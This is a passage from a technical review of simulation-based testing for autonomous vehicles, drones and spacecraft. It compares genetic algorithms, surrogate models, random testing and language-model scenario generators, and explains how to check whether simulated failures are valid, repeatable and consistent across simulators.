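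Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, gives a simple example. A vehicle has to reach a goal and then a recovery point, and the tester can move one obstacle. There are four possible outcomes, since the vehicle may reach both points, only the goal, only the recovery point, or neither. If M(x) is the outcome with the obstacle at position x, the search looks for pairs of positions with

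‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and M(x) ≠ M(x′),

where ε is a small distance. Such a pair is useful to a developer because almost everything in the two tests is the same. If the vehicle reaches the goal in one and turns back in the other, the developer can compare the two records and look for the decision that made the difference.

The method simulates a first batch of tests and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the outcomes of untried tests and how uncertain each estimate is. It uses this model to choose a next batch of tests likely to reveal most about the boundaries, then repeats the process. In a demonstration on an artificial function of two inputs, the predicted boundaries were vague after 50 tests and sharply defined after 550. A clustering program then groups the tests by outcome and ranks them by how close they are to a boundary, which gives the engineer a varied set. The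 method is not a genetic algorithm, but a genetic algorithm could pursue the same aim if its fitness function rewarded tests that lie close to a test with a different outcome.

US naval testing facilities used the resulting software to find conditions that trigger faults in underwater vehicles, and Mullins's team ran some of the scenarios in the water with a real vehicle. The team examined boundaries for outcomes such as entering a forbidden area and aborting the mission. The work also showed that a boundary is rarely sharp. In repeated simulations of one scenario, small errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position caused large changes in when it decided to return home. Two neighbouring tests can therefore end differently by chance, so the tester has to repeat both to know whether the small change between them mattered.

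Boundary tests show where a system starts to fail, but they tend to be the mildest failures of their kind, since a slightly different test would have passed. An engineer who wants to know how severe a collision can get still needs to search for the worst case.

### Predicting scores instead of simulating

Each score usually requires running a simulation. A surrogate model is a fast approximation that predicts the score, so the program can skip simulating tests that are unlikely to be useful.

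In the 2016 study, one simulation of PeVi took about two minutes on a laptop. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests spread over the ranges of five inputs, including the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and trained a neural network to predict each of their three measures. They checked the networks' accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.99 for the distance to the car, 0.84 for the distance to the warning area and 0.89 for the time to collision.

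The program gives each of these predictions a margin of error wide enough to contain the true value 95% of the time. If it predicts a least distance of 6 metres with a margin of 1.5 metres, the optimistic value is 4.5 metres. If the program already has enough tests that beat the new test's optimistic values on all three measures, it discards the new test without simulating it. It always simulates a test before keeping it.

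With a population of 10, the surrogate reduced the number of simulations per generation from 10 to 7.9. In 40 searches of 150 minutes each, its results were better on average than those of plain NSGA-II, but the difference was not statistically significant. The worst search with the surrogate was much better than the worst without it, which matters if a team has time for only one search.

These figures leave out the time needed to generate the training data. A thousand simulations at two minutes each take about 33 hours, while a 150-minute search has time for only about 75. The surrogate saved the equivalent of about 20 simulations per search, so a team would have to run about 50 searches to recover that time. The surrogate therefore makes sense for a system that engineers test repeatedly, provided the old predictions still hold after each change to the software. They did for PeVi because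 its scores did not depend on the software, but they might not for a system that brakes.

When a surrogate wrongly predicts that a test is safe, the program discards the test without simulating it, so the error goes undetected. A false prediction of danger only wastes the two minutes it takes to simulate the test and get its true score. False predictions of safety are most likely where failures are rare or the outcome changes abruptly, because the training data contain few such cases. A high R² is little reassurance, since it measures the fit over all tests, and most of them are harmless.

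The 95% margin also gives less protection than it seems to. The researchers calculate a 2.5% chance that a true score is better than its optimistic prediction, and infer that the search behaves like plain NSGA-II in 97.5% of generations. But each generation involves 30 predictions, three for each of 10 tests. If the errors are independent, the chance that no true score beats its optimistic prediction is 0.975^30, or about 47%. A single miss need not change which tests survive, so the true share of generations that match plain NSGA-II lies somewhere between 47% and 97.5%.

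In their 2018 study of emergency braking, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues trained a decision tree to choose where to search, and simulated every test. The tree repeatedly splits the tests by simple conditions to separate critical ones from harmless ones. In one early tree, 21% of 1,200 tests were critical. The share was 69% among tests with a curve radius of 10 to 40 metres, a pedestrian moving at 7.2 kilometres an hour or more, and a walking direction below 218.6 degrees.

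The program runs NSGA-II for five generations inside each group in which most tests are critical. It then builds a new tree from all the results so far and repeats. Over 15 searches of 24 hours, this produced 731 distinct critical tests, 78% more than the 411 from plain NSGA-II. The critical regions shrank from an average of 17.2% of the input space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last, so engineers also got a fairly precise description of when the system fails. However, the researchers measured only how well the trees fitted the tests they were built from, not how well they predicted new ones.

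A tree can misdirect the search if its labels are wrong. In early results, curved roads did not appear among the critical regions, although the camera detects pedestrians late on a bend. The researchers traced this to an error in the system's own time-to-collision output, which had caused some collisions to be labelled harmless. A search guided by those labels would have avoided curved roads, where the system was weakest. Engineers found the error because they could read the tree's conditions and compare them with what they expected, which is much harder with a neural network.

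Researchers have since used learned models in other ways. Mullins trained a neural network to imitate the vehicle's decisions, so that simulations could run faster than real time. Because the network replaces the system under test, any failure it produces needs a second run with the real software. RILaST, from 2025, uses its network to propose tests and scores them in the full simulator. EVITA and the two-stage method, both from 2026, also take their scores from simulated runs. For one of their two driving systems, Cavaleri and colleagues save time by using a rougher score in EVITA, which attributes a change of plan to a nearby car. This attribution is quick to check but sometimes wrong. In a sample they inspected, such false alarms had a negligible effect on the results.

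## Comparing a genetic algorithm with random testing and other generators

A genetic algorithm takes more work to set up than random testing. The tester has to design an encoding and a fitness function and choose settings such as the population size, whereas random testing needs only a range for each input. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends largely on how rare failures are.

If 1% of tests fail, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of finding a failure, so a genetic algorithm can improve little on random testing. If 1 in 100,000 fails, 1,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of finding a failure, and it takes about 300,000 to reach 95%. At two minutes per simulation, 300 tests take 10 hours and 300,000 take almost 14 months.

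Searching for rare failures is worthwhile only if the fitness function leads towards them. Suppose a drone crashes only when five independent conditions hold at once, such as a certain wind and a certain speed, and each holds in 1 random test in 10. One random test in 100,000 then ends in a crash. If the fitness score rises with each condition that holds, a search can meet the conditions one at a time and keep those it has already met. This takes about 10 tries per condition, or 50 in total. If the score records only crashes, the search does no better than random testing. Real fitness functions fall between these two extremes.

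Random tests don't depend on each other's results, so a team with 1,000 machines can run 1,000 of them at once. A genetic algorithm with 30 generations needs at least 30 rounds of simulation, however many machines the team has.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should get the same budget, measured in a resource the tester uses. Equal simulation time is a good start, but it leaves out the time spent tuning settings, training a neural network or waiting for a language model. The methods also need the same simulator, input ranges and test oracle. The comparison of scenoRITA with AV-Fuzzer was hard to interpret partly because the two used different simulators.

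One run of each method is weak evidence of which is better, because both depend on random numbers. If two methods are equally good and each gets n runs, the chance that every run of the first beats every run of the second is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n. That chance is 1 in 20 for three runs each, 1 in 252 for five and 1 in 184,756 for ten.

A significance test shows whether a difference is likely to be more than luck, and an effect size shows how large it is. A common effect size for two methods X and Y is

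A = P(X beats Y) + ½ P(X and Y tie),

where the program picks one run of each method at random. A value of 0.5 means that neither method has an advantage, and 1 means that every run of X beat every run of Y. But X can win every time by a margin too small to matter, so the reader also needs the difference in plain units, such as extra failures per hour.

Searches tend to find the same failure repeatedly, so a comparison should count each distinct failure once, which requires a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. The comparison should also include random testing, because a new generator that outperforms other generators may still be no better than random testing.

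### Searching where the answers are known

A search is easiest to judge when someone has already run every test it could choose. That was true in *Automated Test Case Selection for Flight Systems using Genetic Algorithms*, where Barltrop, Clement and colleagues tested the fault protection of NASA's Dawn spacecraft, which was then on its way to the asteroid Vesta. Fault protection is the part of the system that detects faults on board and responds to them.

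Each test injected one fault in one phase of the mission. The encoding listed the phase, the area of the spacecraft, the type of fault and a further detail. Earlier choices limited later ones. For example, a science instrument that is switched off during launch cannot fail then. If a mutation to the phase made the later choices invalid, the program drew new ones at random. This could turn a small mutation into a completely different test, so the researchers made the later choices much more likely to mutate.

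Dawn's engineers had narrowed the possible tests to a manageable number and run them all in roughly random order. The researchers could therefore replay a search by looking up each test's score instead of running the test, and they did this 1,000 times. A live test took about two hours, so 1,000 searches of 100 live tests each would have taken almost 23 years.

The comparison measured how quickly the searches found each of the four highest-scoring tests. With random selection from N tests, the chance of having found a particular one after n tries is n/N. The genetic algorithm matched this for the first 15 tests, because its first generation was random, and was clearly ahead afterwards. A team that could run only 15 tests would therefore have gained nothing from using the genetic algorithm.

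With 1,000 repetitions, luck cannot explain the result. However, the set of tests was small enough to run in full, so a search could find the worst results sooner but could not find anything the engineers would otherwise have missed. The highest-scoring tests also did not necessarily expose the most serious flaws, because the score was a weighted sum of warning signs, such as resource overruns, with weights that experts had chosen by hand.

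The live campaign was less successful. Barltrop and colleagues hoped to run at least 1,000 different scenarios in three months, but a bug in the testbed kept ending runs at random, and they managed 94 in two weeks. They looked for features that appeared at least twice as often as expected by chance, which suggested the search was favouring them. Of the 12 features they list, six led them to errors in the scripts that scored the tests. One script misjudged the radio link to Earth, and another set too strict a limit on where the spacecraft pointed relative to the sun. Most of the other features involved apparent breaches of operating rules or missing configuration steps, which the researchers were still investigating.

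Barltrop and colleagues take the script errors as a solid demonstration that the method points to flaws. The errors were real, though not in the spacecraft. But the team ran no random campaign alongside the live one, and random tests of radio faults would have run into the same faulty script. The live campaign therefore doesn't show that the search found the errors any sooner than random testing would have.

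In *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Betts and Petty (2016) compared a genetic algorithm and a search guided by a surrogate model with Monte Carlo testing and a full enumeration. Each test set the starting conditions and a sequence of faults for a simulated drone trying to fly through an entryway. Both searches did better than Monte Carlo testing at finding the single most challenging test and the 50 tests with the highest average difficulty.

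Enumerating every test matters because a search can beat random testing and still miss the worst case by a wide margin. The worst of n tests drawn at random from N has an average rank of (N + 1)/(n + 1), so the worst of 1,000 random tests out of 100,000 ranks about 100th on average. Only the full results show how much worse the worst test is than the 100th. If the two are almost equally bad, a search has little to add, but if the 100th is harmless and the worst is a crash, a search may be essential.

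The measure based on 50 tests is less informative than it looks, because 50 slight variations on the worst test could score almost perfectly. Enumeration also works only when there are few possible tests, so neither study shows how large the advantage would be when there are too many to enumerate.

### A danger that random testing also found

In *Safety Validation of Sense and Avoid Algorithms using Simulation and Evolutionary Search*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid proposed using an evolutionary search to steer drone simulations towards difficult encounters. In *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms with Agent-Based Simulation and Evolutionary Search*, Zou (2016) later compared this approach with random testing on the home-made version of ACAS Xu. Zou ran five searches of 3,000 encounters with each method, simulated every encounter 100 times, and counted near mid-air collisions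 as accidents.

| Measure | Random testing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accident rate found, range over five searches | 83–88% | 92–97% |
| Average time per search | 1,702 seconds | 979 seconds |
| Encounters with an accident rate above 80%, in the best search | 2 | 1,744 |

The genetic algorithm was faster because its encounters had far more accidents, and a simulation ends as soon as there is an accident. In equal time, it could have tried about 74% more encounters than random testing. All five of its searches found a higher accident rate than any random search, which would happen by chance in 1 case in 252.

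The gap between the highest rates is probably somewhat exaggerated, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance. Suppose 100 encounters all have a true accident rate of 90%. With 100 simulations each, the highest measured rate will be about 97%. The genetic algorithm had hundreds of encounters near the top to pick from, while the best random search had two. Rerunning each method's top encounter with new random disturbances would remove this bias.

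The kind of encounter found probably matters more to a developer than a few percentage points in accident rate. The random encounters with accident rates above 85% commonly involved the same approach from behind that the genetic algorithm found in the earlier study by Zou and colleagues. A developer would have found it with a random search of less than half an hour on an ordinary PC.

If 2 in 3,000 encounters have an accident rate above 80%, a random sample of 3,000 has about an 86% chance of including at least one. Such encounters were uncommon, but not rare enough to require a search. The genetic algorithm's 1,744 examples would be more useful for working out how far the dangerous region extends.

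Zou also tried a deterministic search called DIRECT, which divides the space of possible encounters into boxes and keeps subdividing the promising ones. DIRECT was slightly more effective than the genetic algorithm in fairly easy cases but less effective in harder ones, especially when the score jumped abruptly between similar encounters. Zou concludes that the evolutionary approach has potential but cannot be shown to be the best.

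### What tuning costs

The 979 seconds do not include the time spent tuning the genetic algorithm. Zou chose initial settings fairly arbitrarily and adjusted them by trial and error, raising the mutation rate if the search settled too early and lowering it if it took too long to settle. Random testing has no such settings. A fair comparison would add the time for the trial searches to the genetic algorithm's total, or tune the algorithm on one system and compare the methods on another.

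Settings that work for one system may not suit another. Changing the population size between 10 and 30 made little difference in the Dawn replays, but it had more influence than any other setting in the Graz study of lane-keeping tests. Testers therefore cannot know in advance which setting to tune.

Testers can replace trial and error with a designed experiment, which varies several settings together in a planned pattern to separate the effect of each. Four settings with three values each make 81 combinations, and ten searches per combination make 810 searches. These would take about nine days with Zou's fast simulator. They would take more than a year on one machine with the drone simulator that Humeniuk and Khomh used, where one search takes at least 13 hours. Testers can reduce the time by skipping some combinations or replaying stored results.

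### Giving the search a better start

A genetic algorithm's first generation normally consists of random tests, and starting with more promising ones can save time. Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing*, create part of the first generation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. Their system, RIGAA, learns to build a road from segments or a maze from walls. The reward is based on a quick estimate of how challenging the test will be, so training doesn't require full simulations. The genetic algorithm then improves the tests as usual.

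Humeniuk and colleagues tried RIGAA on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze and on a car's lane-keeping system. Its test suites were 20% more effective than NSGA-II's for the robot and about 12% more effective for the car. For the car, RIGAA also found 24% more failures than AmbieGen and 83% more than Frenetic.

RILaST's lead over AmbieGen on the car was larger still, but the figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show that RILaST finds more failures than RIGAA. A tool's lead over AmbieGen can change with the time limit, the system under test and the definition of a failure.

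Tool competitions deal with part of this problem by running the generators on a common task. The lane-keeping system in the RIGAA study, for example, had featured in a 2022 competition for tools that test cyber-physical systems. The organisers must still decide how to score the results. In Humeniuk and Khomh's drone tests, TUMB found more failures than RILaST, but RILaST's were more diverse, so RILaST scores about 77% higher if the number of failures is multiplied by their diversity. A ranking therefore helps a tester only if its scoring rule matches what the tester needs.

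### Where a random start did just as well

A recent experiment on self-driving cars provides good evidence that a genetic algorithm may add nothing, although it was run mainly to promote another method. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, argue that genetic algorithms tend to settle on a few kinds of failure in dense traffic. Their generator, PToP, chooses where 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians start. A separate program then steers them during the simulation, using a learned model that predicts how dangerous each position is.

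PToP chooses the starting positions in two steps. It draws a set of random candidate scenarios and picks the one that differs most from everything it has already run. It then treats some of the road users in that scenario as particles and moves them in small steps. If x_i is the position and heading of road user i relative to the self-driving car, each step is

x_i ← x_i + (ε/N) × Σ_j [k(x_j, x_i) τ ∇h(x_j) + β ∇k(x_j, x_i)],

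where the second gradient is taken with respect to x_j. Here N is the number of particles, h is the predicted danger, and k measures how similar two particles are. The term with h pulls the particles towards more dangerous positions. The other term pushes them apart, so that they don't all gather in the same place. The constants ε, τ and β set the size of the step and the strength of the two effects. The method is called Stein variational gradient descent.

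The particles are road users within one scenario, so pushing them apart makes that scenario more varied. Only the choice of candidates directly makes scenarios differ from one another.

Liang and colleagues tested Apollo on four maps, with 400 simulations per search and four searches per map. Every method had six hours. Violations included collisions, crossing a solid line, running a red light and stopping for no good reason. The researchers also replaced parts of PToP to see what each contributed. The table shows results averaged over the four maps.

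| How the starting positions were chosen | Tests with a violation | Tests until the tenth violation | Share of the map's starting points involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 19.9% | 57 | 43% |
| Genetic algorithm | 20.2% | 58 | 39% |
| Particles, from random candidates | 19.7% | 57 | 46% |
| Particles, from the most different candidates (PToP) | 22.8% | 47 | 49% |

The genetic algorithm and the random start performed about equally well, so building the genetic algorithm for this task would have brought a tester no benefit. The genetic algorithm found more violations on two maps and fewer on the other two, and it covered less of the map overall.

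One reason for this result is that failures were common. About one random test in five contained a violation, so finding ten violations took fewer than 60 tests and left little room for improvement. The genetic algorithm was also weak. Its score recorded only whether a violation had occurred and how much the scenario differed from others, so near misses did not raise the score. Its mutations drew new values instead of making small changes to existing ones. The result is strong evidence against using this kind of genetic algorithm for this kind of task, but it is little evidence about whether a search with a graded score would help find failures that occur once in 100,000 tests.

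The table also leaves it unclear what makes PToP work. Moving the particles did not increase violations when the candidates were random, and PToP took the lead only when it also picked the most different candidates. Liang and colleagues did not test that simple selection rule on its own. If it accounts for most of the gain, testers could get nearly all the benefit without particles or a model of danger.

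PToP's largest improvement in the violation rate, 27.68%, is relative. Its rate on that map was 23.06%, compared with 18.06% for GARL, which combines a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning, a difference of five violations in every 100 tests. Four searches per map is also a small sample. The researchers added a Wilcoxon test, which makes fewer assumptions than their main significance test, and report that it did not always reach significance. With four pairs of results it could not have done so, because its lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125. On the map with the 27.68% improvement, the averages put PToP two percentage points ahead of the random start, but the confidence interval for that lead is centred just below zero, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

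### Language models as test generators

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) replaces the genetic algorithm with two language models. A small model, the Student, writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario gives each of two other cars a speed and one of eight positions around the self-driving car for each of six ten-second steps. A more capable model, the Teacher, receives the latest results and gives the Student advice when progress stalls, such as having one car cut in while the other blocks the escape route.

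Ghazal and colleagues compared this method with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that searches the same grid of positions, and with ChatScene, which uses a language model to turn written descriptions into scenarios but gets no feedback from the simulator. They ran each method ten times on one motorway-like map, with the simulator's built-in autopilot driving the car under test. These are the results with the autopilot driving at the speed limit.

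| Generator | Tests ending in a collision | Average time to collision | Collisions per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 91% | 17.4 seconds | 128 |
| PAFOT | 78% | 22.4 seconds | 162 |
| ChatScene | 52% | 30.3 seconds | 42 |

The ranking of Teach-to-Crash and PAFOT seems to depend on the measure. Every Teach-to-Crash run had a higher share of collisions than every PAFOT run, so the effect size A is 1. For collisions per simulated hour, A is 0.25, so PAFOT was ahead in three-quarters of the possible pairs of runs. The researchers suggest that PAFOT found a way to cause collisions almost instantly in a few runs.

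However, PAFOT's figures are inconsistent. A test ends at the collision or after 60 seconds. If 78% of tests end after an average of 22.4 seconds and the rest last 60, the average test takes about 31 seconds, which gives 91 collisions an hour, not the reported 162. The same calculation gives 42 for ChatScene, exactly as reported, and 155 for Teach-to-Crash. When the autopilot drove 20% slower, PAFOT's collisions took 25 seconds on average, so it could cause at most 144 an hour even if every test ended in a collision, but the reported rate is 197. PAFOT's times or its hourly rates must have been computed differently, so its lead in collisions per hour is doubtful.

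The Teacher's contribution is also unclear. Ghazal and colleagues point out that scenarios written with its advice account for 77% of the collisions, but they also make up 78% of all scenarios. Those scenarios ended in a collision slightly less often than the ones the Student wrote without advice (91% compared with 93%). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advice, because the Teacher steps in only when the search is going badly. A fair test would run the Student alone for the whole budget.

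Teach-to-Crash also had the most distinct collisions by the researchers' count, about 405 per run compared with 236 for PAFOT. The researchers distinguish collisions by the other cars' planned positions and speeds, with speeds grouped into bands of 10 miles an hour. If one car's planned speed moves into the next band for a single step, the collision counts as new, even if the crash is the same. As a result, almost all of Teach-to-Crash's roughly 409 collisions per run count as distinct.

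The experiment has no random baseline, which matters because collisions were so common. Two cars that keep changing position right beside the car under test may well hit it often without any search. Ghazal and colleagues don't report the total running time or the delay and cost of using the language models, and they don't claim that their method is efficient. Their results suggest that language models can produce collisions reliably on this grid, but a tester would need those figures and a random baseline to decide whether the models are worth using.

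## Checking whether a failing test is valid

A simulated failure may not be caused by a fault in the system under test. Another car may have turned more sharply than its tyres would allow, the simulator may have malfunctioned, or the crash may have been unavoidable. Engineers can check for these possibilities in five steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The early steps need little more than the record of the run, and the last needs a real vehicle or aircraft.

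### Is the test possible?

The engineer should check both the motion the test specified and the motion the simulator recorded, since the two can differ. A car moving at speed v and turning at rate ω has a sideways acceleration of vω. If another car swerves by 30 degrees in half a second at 54 kilometres an hour, its sideways acceleration is 15.7 metres per second squared, or 1.6 times gravity. Ordinary tyres cannot provide that, so a crash caused by the swerve is not evidence against the system.

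For aircraft, the engineer checks speed, bank angle and climb rate against that aircraft type's limits. Roads must not cross themselves or bend too sharply for any car to follow. The weather, speeds and road types must also be within the operational design domain. Traffic rules need more care, because real drivers break them. A car that runs a red light can be a legitimate part of a test, but the engineer then has to ask who caused the crash.

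Many generators try to remove impossible tests before simulating them. The simplest way is to generate tests and reject the invalid ones, as Frenetic does with about half of its roads. This adds little time if the check takes milliseconds and a simulation takes minutes, but longer tests are less likely to be valid. If each segment of a road has a 90% chance of being valid, independently of the others, 35% of roads with 10 segments are valid but only 4% of those with 30.

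Repairing a test keeps most of it but can distort the search. For example, if Frenilla moved every excessive curvature to the nearest limit, many of its new bends would be exactly as sharp as its rules allow. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) instead replaces an invalid road with a new random one. This avoids the clustering at the limit, but the new road inherits nothing from its parents.

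Testers can also choose an encoding that prevents many impossible tests. If a test lists steering angles and accelerations, rather than positions, and keeps them within the vehicle's limits, the vehicle can follow every path the search generates. The program still has to reject some tests, such as those in which two vehicles start in the same place. The encoding can also exclude valid tests. If its limits assume a dry road and sound tyres, the search will never produce a skid or a burst tyre. A sensible compromise is to build the firm physical limits into the encoding, reject any impossible tests that remain, and log the reason for each rejection.

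### Could anyone have avoided the collision, and who caused it?

For a car heading towards an obstacle, the engineer can start with the stopping distance. At speed v, with reaction time ρ and maximum deceleration b, the car needs

vρ + v²/(2b).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. A driver who takes one second to react needs 26 metres to stop and will hit the pedestrian. A system that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs only 15 metres. The collision therefore counts as avoidable if the standard is the best available machine, but not if it is a competent human driver.

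Whether the collision was avoidable also depends on when the analysis begins. At 30 kilometres an hour, the same human driver would need less than 13 metres to stop. If parked cars hid the pavement, a careful driver might already have slowed down. An engineer who starts the analysis when the pedestrian appears will call the collision unavoidable, but may blame the car's speed if the analysis starts ten seconds earlier.

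The stopping distance ignores steering. To include it, a program can replay the test and search for steering and braking commands that avoid the collision. If it finds any, the collision was physically avoidable, but a failed search doesn't prove the collision was unavoidable. Because the search has access to everyone's future movements, it may also swerve the vehicle before there is any visible reason to. Replaying the test with a model of a competent driver or pilot avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how competent the model is.

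Repeated runs can also provide evidence. Even in the slow approaches from behind that Zou and colleagues found, the drones missed each other in some runs, so those starting conditions did not make a collision inevitable.

Some teams ask experts to judge the test outcome. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) warns that such judgements depend heavily on experience and may be unreliable or subjective. Having two experts judge the same recordings separately would at least show how often they disagree.

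A collision can be avoidable for the system even if somebody else caused it. To assign responsibility, testers need rules for what each party should have done. Zhong and colleagues describe one set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as a formal model for checking that a planning algorithm cannot cause an accident for which its own car is responsible. For one car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

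v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b or harder, and that the front car brakes no harder than B.

The verdict can change with these assumptions. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The required gap is 40 metres if b is 4, but 22 metres if b is 6. A car following at 30 metres is therefore too close if b is 4 but far enough back if b is 6. Two testers who agree on what the recording shows can still blame different drivers if they assume different values of b.

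Testers also disagree about whether a collision should count as a failure only if the tested car is responsible. In their survey, Zhong and colleagues classify AutoFuzz and both searches by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues as looking for collisions that the tested car is responsible for. They list no such restriction for AV-Fuzzer, so its collision count may include some that AutoFuzz would ignore.

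Counting only the collisions that the system under test causes stops a search from filling its results with cars that ram the system. But Zhong and colleagues argue that, to be safer than human drivers, an automated car should also escape avoidable accidents that others cause. Recording responsibility and avoidability separately is better because the team can still study collisions that another driver caused but the system could have avoided.

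In the crash where Apollo was following a car that hit a stationary vehicle, Apollo began to brake too late for braking alone to prevent the collision. The other driver caused the sudden stop, but Apollo controlled its following distance and when it braked. The earlier part of the recording therefore matters, and an engineer can step back through it to the last moment at which braking would have worked, then look at what the system did next.

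### Does the failure repeat?

A flaky simulation gives different results when the same test is repeated. A tester who reruns a failing test and sees it pass may be tempted to dismiss the original failure, but a few passes say little. If a test fails 30% of the time and the runs are independent, the probability that it passes ten times in a row is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Lower failure rates are easier to miss. A test that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten repeats in a row. If all n repeats pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% after ten passes and 3% after a hundred.

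This arithmetic fails if the repeats affect each other or share a hidden condition. Suppose the simulator malfunctions in 30% of sessions, and the test always fails in those sessions and passes in all others. If the tester runs all ten repeats in one session, they all pass with probability 70%, even though the overall failure rate is 30%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes flakiness due to random variation, where the outcomes are independent and follow one distribution, from flakiness due to a changing state.

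The paper suggests a turning point test to tell the two apart. The tester lists the scores in the order of the runs and counts the peaks and troughs, which are scores higher or lower than both neighbours. A random series of n different scores has 2(n − 2)/3 peaks and troughs on average, or 20 for 32 runs. A much lower count suggests that the simulator is drifting. The test works better with a score such as the smallest distance than with pass or fail, because a series of passes and failures has many ties. To prevent drift, the tester can start every repeat from exactly the same state, for example by restarting the simulator.

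The proportion of flaky tests varies widely between test set-ups. The 2022 study of test selection found that 1% to 5% of its self-driving car tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and discarded them from its data. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) compared five combinations of simulator and driving system. The share of tests that flipped between pass and fail ranged from 1%, in a set-up that tested only lane keeping, to 74%. In the CARLA simulator, an end-to-end driving system gave far more flaky results than a modular one.

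In one CARLA test, the car avoided a cyclist in one run and hit the cyclist in another, and both runs looked plausible. In a different test, the car drove normally in one run but in another veered off the road, crossed into a car park and crashed into a building. An engineer might reject the building crash immediately, but would have to rerun the cyclist test to discover that it is flaky.

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, reports that 96 of 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6%) were flaky when each was run ten times. In the simpler MetaDrive simulator, only 3 of 1,000 were. The paper counts a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any safety rule changes between runs, so a scenario in which the car runs one red light in one run and two in the next is flaky although it fails both times. The share that flips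 between pass and fail may therefore be lower. The driving systems and scenarios also differed between the two simulators, so the gap does not come from the simulators alone.

They also measured how quickly repeated runs drift apart, by multiplying together the similarities of every corresponding pair of sensor readings and driving commands. In CARLA, the product fell below 10% on average after 12 simulated seconds. Two runs can match to 99.5% at every point and still score this low, because 12 seconds contain 480 readings and commands, and 0.995⁴⁸⁰ is about 9%.

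Small differences still changed the outcome. In one of the flakiest scenarios, a car on a motorway cuts in front of the car under test. In one run, the other car pulled ahead before changing lanes, and the resulting crash ended the drive. In another, the other car changed lanes while still behind, and the car under test recovered from a milder collision. Across the flaky CARLA scenarios, the number of collisions with other vehicles varied much more than the numbers of most other violations, which is a problem because many fitness functions target these collisions. The researchers also point out a known problem in CARLA's collision detection, which may explain part of the variation.

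In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the repeated runs differed within the first three sensor readings. Osikowicz and colleagues therefore suspect that the differences come from how the simulator sets up a scenario. An engineer who sees such an early difference should check the set-up before investigating the driving software.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several other possible causes of random variation for a simulated mobile robot, including rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the computer processes events, message delays, and variation in the response time of the robot's neural network. The study also includes a lift system whose simulator is deterministic but whose control software uses a genetic algorithm to assign the lifts, so the random variation comes from the system under test.

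If a test fails only on some runs, the tester should fix every random seed in the simulator and the system, then repeat the test. If the results still vary, the cause may be timing or another hidden condition. If they stop varying, the tester can change one seed at a time to see which source of randomness matters. Randomness that represents something real, such as gusts or sensor noise, should stay in the test, whose result is then a failure rate. A drone that crashes in 30% of realistic gusts has a serious weakness even though the test doesn't fail every time.

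Reruns take time, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. On three set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96%. The F1 score is high only if a classifier catches most flaky tests and raises few false alarms. A tester could use the predictions to decide which tests to rerun first, but the predictions don't show whether a failure is real.

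### Do other simulators agree?

A failure that repeats exactly can still come from the simulator, because an error in its tyre or camera model affects every run. Running the same test in another simulator can reveal such errors.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco give the example of a 70-metre road with three bends. The same lane-keeping system stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG. They also cite a study by Borg and colleagues in which two commercial simulators gave inconsistent results for a pedestrian-detection system.

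MultiSim runs each test in two simulators during the search. It builds on NSGA-II-style sorting, with separate objectives for how far the car strays from the centre of the lane in each simulator. Another objective minimises the difference between the two results, and another rewards roads that differ from earlier ones. The search therefore favours roads on which the car does badly in both simulators.

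The researchers then ran a sample of the failing roads five times each in a third simulator. They call a failure valid only if the car fails all five times. This checks whether the failure depends on one simulator, but it would not detect a mistake that all three share.

They tested three lane-keeping systems: DAVE-2 and ViT, two neural networks that steer from camera images, and TCP, which also receives a planned path. The table shows the results of searches run in BeamNG and Donkey and confirmed in Udacity. The last two columns show the results with a classifier that skips roads on which it predicts the simulators will probably disagree.

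| System | Valid share | Valid failures per search | Valid share with classifier | Valid failures with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 98.5% | 23.0 | 92.9% | 25.3 |
| ViT | 98.1% | 15.5 | 97.9% | 15.8 |
| TCP | 25.9% | 4.1 | 44.3% | 8.3 |

For TCP, about three-quarters of the sampled failures that occurred in both of the first two simulators did not recur in the third. Pairing BeamNG with Udacity gave a much higher valid share for TCP, 80%, but only 55% for DAVE-2. A tester therefore cannot assume that a simulator pair that works for one system will work for another. The classifier's average gain of 38% in valid failures comes almost entirely from TCP.

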